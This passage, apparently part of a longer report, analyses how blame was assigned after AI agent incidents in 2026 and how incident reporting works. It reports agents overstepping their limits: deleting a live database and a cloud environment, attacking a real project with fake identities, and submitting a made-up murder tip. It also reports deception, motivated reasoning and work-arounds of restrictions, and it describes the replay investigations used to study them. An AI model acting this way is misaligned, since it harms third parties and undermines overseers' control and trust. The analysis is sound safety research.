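In February 2026, press reports linked an outage at Amazon to the company's own AI coding tool. In April, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In July, an AI model attacked a real software project while a British government institute was testing it. Each agent had enough access to do harm and used it in a way nobody had requested, so the people involved could blame either the agent or whoever gave it access.

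### PocketOS and its suppliers

The PocketOS case closely resembles the loss of Ruth's surveys. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a token (a kind of password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also wiped the backups.

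The founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors" in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X as lifeof_jer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* identifies his targets as Cursor, which was running Claude, and Railway. If that is right, Crane treated the model as part of the tool and did not blame Anthropic separately. Carro and Lagnado's participants similarly blamed the tool that carried out the hacking more than the language model that planned it.

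Crane also published a confession in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Such confessions are unreliable evidence of what caused a failure, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* cautioned readers about details from the chatbot.

PocketOS had configured part of the system itself. According to The Verge, the company had not realised that the token allowed this kind of access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* begins its account earlier than Crane did, with Cursor's access to live infrastructure, and faults PocketOS for not keeping the agent strictly in a test environment. Under the Path Model, PocketOS had some capacity to prevent the loss, because it could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. Not knowing what the token could do would reduce its blame,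 though an outsider might think it should have checked. Railway was in a better position to know what its tokens allowed.

ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, joined the public discussion and helped restore Crane's data within an hour. Crane's post had drawn 4.5 million views, so Railway had a strong reason to help whether or not it thought it was at fault.

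### Amazon's "user error"

The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) cites Amazon employees who described a 13-hour interruption to one system at the company's cloud computing division in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The outage affected one service in parts of mainland China.

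Amazon disputed that its Kiro coding tool had caused an AWS outage. A spokesperson told CRN that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). In its full statement, which Engadget published in *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), the company said such incidents could happen with any developer tool.

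Amazon had developed and deployed Kiro, set the access rules and employed the engineers. Blaming the user therefore shifted the fault within the company, from a product it sells to its own employees.

Amazon's account was at least partly right. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, explains that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. Those permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did so. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted it, but might well have tried a smaller repair first.

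Some employees blamed people higher up in the company. One senior employee, quoted in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, said that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". According to the Financial Times, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked whether they did. If the outages were foreseeable, the managers who set this target could have foreseen them as well as the engineers could. However, the employees spoke anonymously, some were sceptical of the tools, and they may have wanted to defend colleagues whom the company was blaming.

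Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. These changes fit its claim that people were at fault, but they also suggest that its earlier process had let one person's mistake through. Amazon also called the claim of a second outage "entirely false", although several employees had told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool was involved in one.

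### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, blamed both itself and the model from the start. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

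In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer. The agent then tried to discredit Demir from another fake account, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

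AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which normally block dangerous activity. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI acknowledged all of this and that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. But it did not think the set-up fully explained the attacks, because agents had sometimes behaved this way even with the correct instructions.

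Others chose one side. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which treats the institute as the attacker and the models as its instruments (Willison, 2026). In its first statement, Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, emphasizing testing and saying little about its own model (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

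Anthropic had described some other incidents in similar terms a few days before. Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests by an outside company. Forkast reports that Anthropic considered one of these cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its makers intend. The models had been told that they had no internet connection, but they had a misconfigured one. Even so, in September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards concluding that its targets were simulated.

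The table compares the three main incidents.

| | PocketOS | Amazon | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic (model), Cursor (tool) | Amazon | Anthropic, for most of the actions |
| Who configured the access | PocketOS and Railway | Amazon staff | AISI |
| First public blame | Founder blamed his suppliers | Employees blamed unsupervised use of AI; Amazon blamed user error | AISI blamed the model's conduct and its own set-up |
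| Later change | Reporters pointed to PocketOS's own choices | Amazon kept to its account | AISI and Anthropic examined the model's faults more closely |
| Response | Railway's chief executive helped restore the data | Peer review and training | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring and checks on tasks |

### Did the model misunderstand or misbehave?

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the most serious run. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the test. If it had good grounds for this, it had misunderstood a confusing situation, and AISI would deserve more of the blame. If it had ignored evidence that the people were real, the model would be more at fault, and therefore so would the company that trained it.

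Both organisations tested this with replays, in which researchers restart a language model from a saved point in its record, change one detail and see what it does next. Nobody can do this with a human driver after a crash. A simulator supplied the internet's responses, so the model could not harm anyone.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replays. During a long task, software periodically replaces the older part of a model's record with a summary that the model writes. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some replays they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it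 about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's own replays, which covered more of the run. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the figures, which the table shows alongside AISI's.

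| Investigator | Where the replay began | What changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic | Early | Its earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late | The record now showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
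| AISI | Just before submitting the code | 16 statements about the maintainer | Continued in 25 of 25 |
| AISI | Just before submitting the code | The same statements and an order not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

The results seem to conflict, because a reminder about real people had a large effect in Anthropic's early replays and none in AISI's replays. Timing may explain the difference, since Anthropic's corrections also did very little once the attack was under way. The company suggests that the model had built up a kind of "momentum" by then. But Anthropic's early edit also changed the model's reasoning, while AISI's additions left the model to infer what the facts implied. The replays do not show whether the timing or the type of edit mattered more.

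Correcting the misunderstanding late in the run did not stop the attack, so it cannot fully explain these results. That does not establish deliberate wrongdoing. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Asking Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer may have made it consider something it had otherwise overlooked. In a person, we would call such an oversight carelessness, which the Path Model treats differently from intending harm.

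The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also poor. In 90% of its answers to a direct question about this, it cited a file that the maintainer used to guide an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues found no invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its tasks, but they had too little information about the training to confirm this.

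The same replays are also evidence against AISI's configuration. With an explicit order not to attack, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 replays, and AISI had given no such order in the original test. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise the three replays in which it carried on, which is fair, because an agent should not need more than one such order. Still, a clear instruction might have prevented the incident, though the replays cannot establish this because the order came on top of 16 other additions.

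### Changing the model instead of the set-up

Järviniemi and colleagues also compared eight models in the same set-up, a series of 100 simulated hacking challenges that each had a tempting target outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, two other models in 7% or 8%, and the remaining four in 1% or less. If the set-up alone explained the attacks, these rates should have been much closer together.

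A low rate does not always mean a better-behaved model. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so an easier target might have changed the result. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, and it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet.

Newer Anthropic models rarely attacked, possibly because Anthropic had improved their training. But they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore considers the reason for the improvement unclear, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

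They also weighed the misconfiguration differently. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" but judged its overreach somewhat less severe than in one of the earlier incidents, because Mythos 5 had first tried permitted methods and the faulty prompt had made it very difficult or impossible to succeed with them. Anthropic added that the safeguards on its released model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately, which draws attention back to AISI's decision to switch such safeguards off.

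AISI's October report focuses on the model, but AISI did not withdraw its earlier admission. AISI (2026) maintains that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Both organisations relied heavily on what the model wrote about its own reasoning, and they discussed their findings with each other while working. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review that it said in August it was planning.

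### The quarrel over "rogue AI"

In September, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, warned AI companies against blaming "rogue" systems. He held that the humans who operate AI tools are accountable (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*).

Brinsa argues that calling an agent "rogue" may describe an alarming event but does not explain how the agent got the power to cause harm. Brinsa also objects to verbs such as "decide" and "refuse", which make software sound like an employee who ignored company policy. In Brinsa's view, investigators should ask who wrote the instructions, who granted the authority and who controls the evidence.

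The bank-hacking experiments give this some support, since participants blamed the AI much more when the story described it as taking the initiative. But Joo's results showed that people can blame the AI more without blaming the company less. An experiment could test the phrase directly by showing people the same incident under two headlines, one about a rogue agent and the other about a misconfigured one.

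The companies in these three incidents rarely used the excuse that an AI had gone rogue. Journalists supplied the word "rogue" in the headlines about PocketOS and AISI. Crane wanted his suppliers held accountable, while Amazon blamed people rather than its AI. A company that sells an agent has an obvious reason to blame people, since customers may avoid a tool that deletes things on its own initiative. A company that uses somebody else's agent has more to gain from calling it rogue.

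The opposite worry is that companies will describe every failure as a misconfiguration and leave the model as it is. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during security testing. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes the company's conclusion that, without proper safeguards, agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Järviniemi and colleagues provide the best evidence for taking the model's role in such failures seriously. If AISI had cut off internet access and done nothing else, Mythos 5 would have kept the same tendencies, which could have reappeared when someone else connected it.

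OpenAI's wording also shows why critics are suspicious. Saying that "no human directed" the attack could suggest that no human was at fault, even though people had trained the models, granted their access and chosen their safeguards. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* treats the attack as a failure of both alignment and containment, which seems the better description.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ferguson is concerned with who must answer for the harm, and the researchers with what needs fixing. Finding a fault in a model shifts attention from whoever configured it to the company that built it, so it does not excuse humans. Blaming only the configuration would excuse the developer, and blaming a rogue agent could excuse both the developer and the configurer.

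Ferguson's record makes it unclear how far he would hold developers responsible. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that Ferguson dissented two years ago when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that a developer should not be penalised merely because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. That argument is consistent with holding a company responsible for its own agents, but it does not settle who is responsible when a fault in a developer's model causes a customer's agent to do harm. Zweifel-Keegan also cautions that criminal hacking laws may cover less than consumer protection law.

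### The limits of public accounts

The parties' public statements may not show whom they blamed in private. Crane had customers to reassure and Amazon had a product to sell, so their accounts protected them, though both may have been sincere. AISI's admission that it had reconsidered internet access too slowly is more convincing because it could damage the institute's reputation as a careful tester. Anthropic's harsh description of its own model is more convincing for the same reason, although the company could point to newer models that had behaved better.

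The incidents also lack a human comparison. Crane might have written a similar post about a contractor who deleted his database, or he might have blamed the contractor alone. Amazon might have said "user error" about an engineer who made the same change by hand, but newspapers probably wouldn't have asked. Replays can compare one model with another, but not show how the parties would have divided the blame if a person had been in the model's place.

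Few failures receive as much attention as these. The public learned of the PocketOS deletion because the founder posted about it, and of the Amazon outage because employees spoke to reporters. Amazon never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. AISI disclosed its own incident, but only after its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

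Even a developer that searches for failures can miss them. When Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, it found three break-ins but missed a fourth from January, which its staff discovered while gathering records for METR. A false tip that a Claude model sent to Philadelphia police was not discovered for two months. A firm that quietly restores a backup also has no reason to tell the public whom it blamed. The publicly known incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents fail or how people usually assign blame afterwards.

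## Does the prospect of blame make people report AI failures or hide them?

Developers and regulators learn about many AI failures only because someone reports them. In aviation and medicine, people seem to report more when they expect less punishment, although fear is only one of several reasons for staying silent. Researchers have barely tested whether the same is true of reporting AI failures. Blame can also encourage reports, because people who hold someone else responsible have a reason to complain.

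### From failure to report

People outside Ruth's office can learn about the deleted surveys only if someone inside it notices the loss first. Ana notices at once because the folder is empty. If the agent had deleted only files that nobody needed for a year, her colleagues might have blamed whoever last tidied the drive.

Ana would then have to decide that the agent had failed. If she blames her own wording, as some users of language models do, she would have only her own mistake to report. Tom might notice a badly chosen permission, correct it in a minute and see no need to report it.

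Even if Tom and Ruth both think the agent failed, Tom may worry about losing his job and Ruth about losing a client. People who blame someone else have less to fear, which may be why the founder of PocketOS, who blamed his suppliers, posted publicly online about his deleted database.

Finally, Ana needs somewhere to send a report. She could write to the deployer's help desk, but if it closed her complaint as user error, the developer might never hear about the problem.

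If blame works this way, failures that reporters can blame on something else should be overrepresented in reports. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fits this prediction. It analysed 266 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about medical devices that use machine learning, and traced 93% of the events to the device and 7% to how people had used it. The events traced to use were four times as likely to have harmed someone. Perhaps people report their own mistakes mainly when an injury makes it hard to stay silent. Alternatively, mistakes in use could be rarer and more dangerous than device faults. The reports cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported.

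### Limited immunity for pilots

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia as it approached Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, and NASA removes names before sharing information from them.

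Pilots also get limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, though it can still record the violation. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it excludes pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

Denmark provides a better test of whether immunity increases reporting than a large number of reports alone, because it changed its law in 2001 to protect aviation staff who reported incidents. Reports from Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network. Controllers are very unlikely to have become sixty times more careless, so most of the increase must have come from greater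 willingness to report. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so protection from punishment was not the only cause.

### Why hospital staff stay silent

Many hospital staff expect their mistakes to count against them. In 2018, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality published survey results from 382,834 staff at 630 hospitals. On average, 47% of answers to the questions about punishment for mistakes were favourable, the lowest figure for any of the survey's 12 topics.

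In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) compared drug errors in eight hospital units. The units with better-regarded managers had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson argued that nurses in these units felt safer discussing mistakes, so researchers detected more of them. The study was small, but it shows why a low number of reports can mean that staff feel unsafe discussing mistakes.

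Other studies suggest that fear is not the main obstacle. In *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia. The most common complaint, mentioned by 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses, was that they received no feedback after reporting. Only 43% of the doctors knew how to get a report form, compared with 88% of the nurses.

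Staff may also leave an event unreported because they don't think it needs reporting. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff did not consider most of these events reportable, often because they saw the harm as an expected complication or did not think anyone had made a mistake. Promising not to punish them would have made little difference in such cases.

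### Just culture and its critics

Just culture is a safety policy that encourages people to report errors by not punishing honest ones, while still allowing punishment for reckless acts. In a 2001 guide for hospital managers, the engineer and lawyer David Marx distinguished between honest slips, risks that people drift into without recognising the danger, and dangers that people knowingly ignore. In later versions, managers console people who made a slip, coach those who drifted into a risk and discipline those who were reckless. The psychologist James Reason proposed a related test of whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing.

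Critics object that protecting people who report their errors from punishment can shield negligence. They are partly right, because the policy deliberately spares some people who should have been more careful. An organisation that investigates itself can also describe a reckless act as an honest error to protect its reputation. But this protection need not rule out other remedies. The American pilots' scheme limits only what the FAA can do, so an injured passenger can still sue.

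The opposite risk is that the protection fails when people most need it. A hospital can promise not to punish honest errors, but that promise does not bind prosecutors. In 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at a Tennessee hospital, took the wrong drug from a computerised cabinet and gave it to a patient, who died. She admitted the mistake straight away. The hospital dismissed her, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Prosecutors pointed to the warnings she had overlooked, while nurses' groups feared that the case would discourage others from reporting mistakes.

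Under Reason's test, if most people in Tom's position would have let the agent delete files, the fault lies more with the default settings or the lack of training than with him. The test would be hard to apply because companies have used such agents for only a short time, so there may be no established practice to compare him with.

### What carries over to AI

Independent collection, limited immunity and feedback could all work for employees such as Tom and Ana. A body that can't punish them could collect their reports, and their employer could promise not to discipline them for honest mistakes.

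Employees who hide their use of AI also have a reason for silence that pilots lack, because they cannot easily report an AI's mistake without admitting that they used it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey covering 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of employees said that they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. The survey measured hidden use, so the effect on reporting is an inference.

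A person using a chatbot at home has no employer to fear, so a promise not to punish them makes no difference. They also have no training in what counts as a failure and no professional duty to report one, and they may not want strangers to read the conversation. The hospital studies suggest that a simple form and a reply would help these users more than immunity.

Just culture protects individuals who had little control over the system they worked in, whereas a company that develops or deploys AI usually controls the system and earns money from it. Waiving penalties for a company in exchange for a report might produce more information but could also reduce the company's incentive to prevent failures.

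### How databases record blame

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists an alleged developer, an alleged deployer and the parties allegedly harmed or nearly harmed. The word "alleged" is sensible because most entries rely on news reports. The database has no separate field for the user or the configurer. An entry about Ruth's surveys would probably name the two software companies and Ruth's firm, and mention Tom and Ana only in the description, if at all.

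The database lists some users as deployers. When scammers use another company's software to imitate someone's voice, for example, it often lists the scammers as the deployers. This makes sense for deliberate fraud, but it puts people who misuse a product in the same field as companies that sell one. A count of how often deployers cause harm would therefore mix the two groups.

Many entries also use an MIT classification of whether an AI, a human or something else was the main cause of the risk. The case of the deleted surveys fits this badly, because the agent chose the command, Tom gave it permission and the deployer left the confirmation step off. An editor who chose "AI" would leave out the human decisions, while choosing "human" would not distinguish Tom from the deployer.

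The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies events as incidents or hazards based on harm rather than blame, but a headline can still suggest who was at fault. An April entry, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (OECD, 2026), describes tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail and cheating. The headline presents Claude as the culprit, and readers learn only from the summary that this happened in simulations and harmed nobody.

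Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose giving investigators the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. In Ruth's case, these records could show the delete permission and the missing confirmation step, even if Ana's report mentioned only the empty folder.

### Who has to report by law

The European Union and California both place the main duty to report on companies. The table summarises their rules.

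| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The authority in the country where a serious incident happened | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
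| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, which are trained with very large amounts of computing power | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

A provider under the EU law is usually the developer, but it can also be a company that builds a product on someone else's model and sells it under its own name. Deployers of high-risk systems must also report, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. People using AI for private purposes have no such duty.

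Article 73 has had little practical effect so far. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

Article 73 also requires a provider to judge its own part in the harm. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that blames an accident on a careless user might conclude that there is no such link. The law guards against this by covering harm that a system causes indirectly, so a user's mistake does not by itself excuse the provider from reporting.

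SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a narrow set of events. They include a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The public can also send reports to the state, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Neither law would have required anyone to report the loss of Ruth's surveys, which injured nobody and involved an ordinary office tool.

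### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, an AI model sent a false murder tip to the police, and nobody noticed for more than two months. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings.

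The model wrote that it might have information about a case and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." It left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip went into the spam records and never reached investigators. Marking it as spam probably limited the harm, but also gave the police no reason to ask who had written it.

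The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. Police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Fear of blame might account for some of the other nine, but the company may also have needed that time to check the facts. Fear could explain the first 72 days only if it had discouraged Anthropic from looking, and there is no sign of this. Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had searched about 481 million transcripts after earlier break-ins by its models and had found no further cases as severe. The company considers the false tip much less severe, so a search for break-ins could easily have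 missed it.

A stricter deadline would not have helped. On the published facts, neither SB 53 nor the EU law seems to have required a report, since the tip injured nobody and the website was American. Even if SB 53 had applied, its 15-day deadline would have run from 28 September, and Anthropic told the police well before it expired. To shorten the delay, a rule would have to require companies to monitor what their agents do.

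The police and Anthropic described the fault differently. The police said technology companies were responsible for stopping their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They also objected that the AI had presented information it made up as coming from a person who knew about a homicide. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents it disclosed that week to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it cannot complete a task.

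This explanation fits the false tip less well than it fits some of the other incidents. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform tasks on live websites, so it was foreseeable that the model would submit a form, though not that it would make up evidence. The company's response addressed both the set-up and the model. It stopped the automated testing process, added a check to future tests, turned off internet access for all internal testing, and is changing how it trains its models.

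Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic said it did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly because doing so risked exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia police chose to identify themselves. Their statement mentioned that Anthropic planned to publish its report that Friday, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Victims can thus have their own reasons to keep a failure secret or make it public, whatever the company wants.

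### Would punishment for silence work better?

The American government responded to these disclosures by pressuring AI companies rather than offering them protection. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) reports that the Trump administration warned AI companies that they must secure their systems. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that a White House task force also told companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents immediately and to cooperate with law enforcement, which the task force called "not optional".

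NASA's system keeps pilots' reports from the agency that can punish them, whereas this demand ties disclosure to law enforcement. It might still work, because large companies have lawyers and records, and a company that hides an incident risks a worse scandal if someone else reveals it. But a company that must disclose whatever it finds has less reason to search hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents. The disclosures of 2026 cannot show which effect is stronger, because nobody can count the incidents that companies missed or hid.

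Researchers have proposed combining mandatory reporting with protection for people who report. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend mandatory reports for some incidents alongside voluntary reports and reports from the public. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, call for standard forms for reporting flaws, legal protection for outside researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer it may concern. Sharing reports in this way would address the problem the TWA crew faced in 1974, when United had warned only its own pilots.

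These proposals have support from older fields but little direct testing with AI. Governments also haven't settled what companies should monitor and disclose, a gap that IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) identified in August after a series of incidents with AI agents. In a trial, researchers could give employees at different firms the same AI tool and reporting form, but promise immunity for honest mistakes at only half the firms. By planting known errors in the tool's output, they could measure what share of the errors each group reported, which existing databases can't show.

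A better reporting system would still not have helped the Philadelphia police in July, because they had an anonymous tip in a spam folder and no indication that an AI had written it. Only Anthropic had the records that could connect the tip to its model.

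## Does the prospect of blame make people supervise AI more carefully?

Fear of blame might lead people to supervise AI carefully enough to prevent a failure, though it can also keep them from reporting one. If Ana knew she would have to answer for what the agent did, she might read its plan before letting it access the shared drive. Managers usually count on this when they make an employee accountable for an AI system.

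People can also respond to the threat of blame by protecting themselves. Ana might approve everything the agent proposes, reasoning that nobody could fault her for using the firm's own software. She might write long notes to prove that she asked for the right thing, or refuse to use the agent and sort the files by hand. We expect more of this when she can't change what the agent does, because extra care would then protect neither the files nor her.

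### Accountable for what?

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for evidence. It leads people to overlook problems the aid failed to flag, or to follow wrong advice even when other information contradicts it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces these mistakes. Students in a simulated flight task tracked a target and watched a set of gauges, with help from an aid that was sometimes wrong.

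Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes, but those held accountable for responding quickly or tracking the target well did not. Checking the aid takes time, so people who are accountable for speed have a reason to skip that step. Amazon's target for how many of its developers used AI each week gave developers even less reason to check, since they could meet it without looking at the AI's work.

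*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with professional pilots flying simulated routes. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because they already answer for their flying every working day. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This does not prove that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

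Accountability has mixed effects outside aviation too. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability makes people think harder mainly when they learn about it before forming an opinion. It also helps if they must explain to a well-informed audience, whose view they don't know, how they reached a decision. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it. If Ruth had told everyone how pleased she was with the new agent, Ana might feel more pressure to approve its work than to question it.

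The students and the pilots had instruments that could reveal the aid's mistakes, and they were free to overrule it. These experiments therefore support the first prediction only for people who can check the aid.

### The same question with current AI

No direct replication with a current language model seems to exist yet. The nearest recent evidence is a study of more than 1,200 managers, reported by the consulting firm BCG in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers described an AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. Individual people's share of the accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the AI's share rose by 8.

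The description is plausible. In 2024, the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" much like human ones, but it later backed away from part of the plan (Fortune, 2026).

Less accountability went with less checking, as the first prediction implies. But the researchers changed the description of the AI, not the managers' accountability, and the description could have affected accountability and checking separately. A manager may check a colleague's work less carefully than a program's output out of trust or politeness.

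Careful supervision is harder to keep up when the AI is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. They spent less time and effort, and more often picked the candidate the AI recommended. The experiment did not vary accountability, so it can't show whether the threat of blame would have kept them alert. Supervisors who see the AI get hundreds of cases right may stop expecting a failure they could be blamed for.

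### When following the advice feels safer

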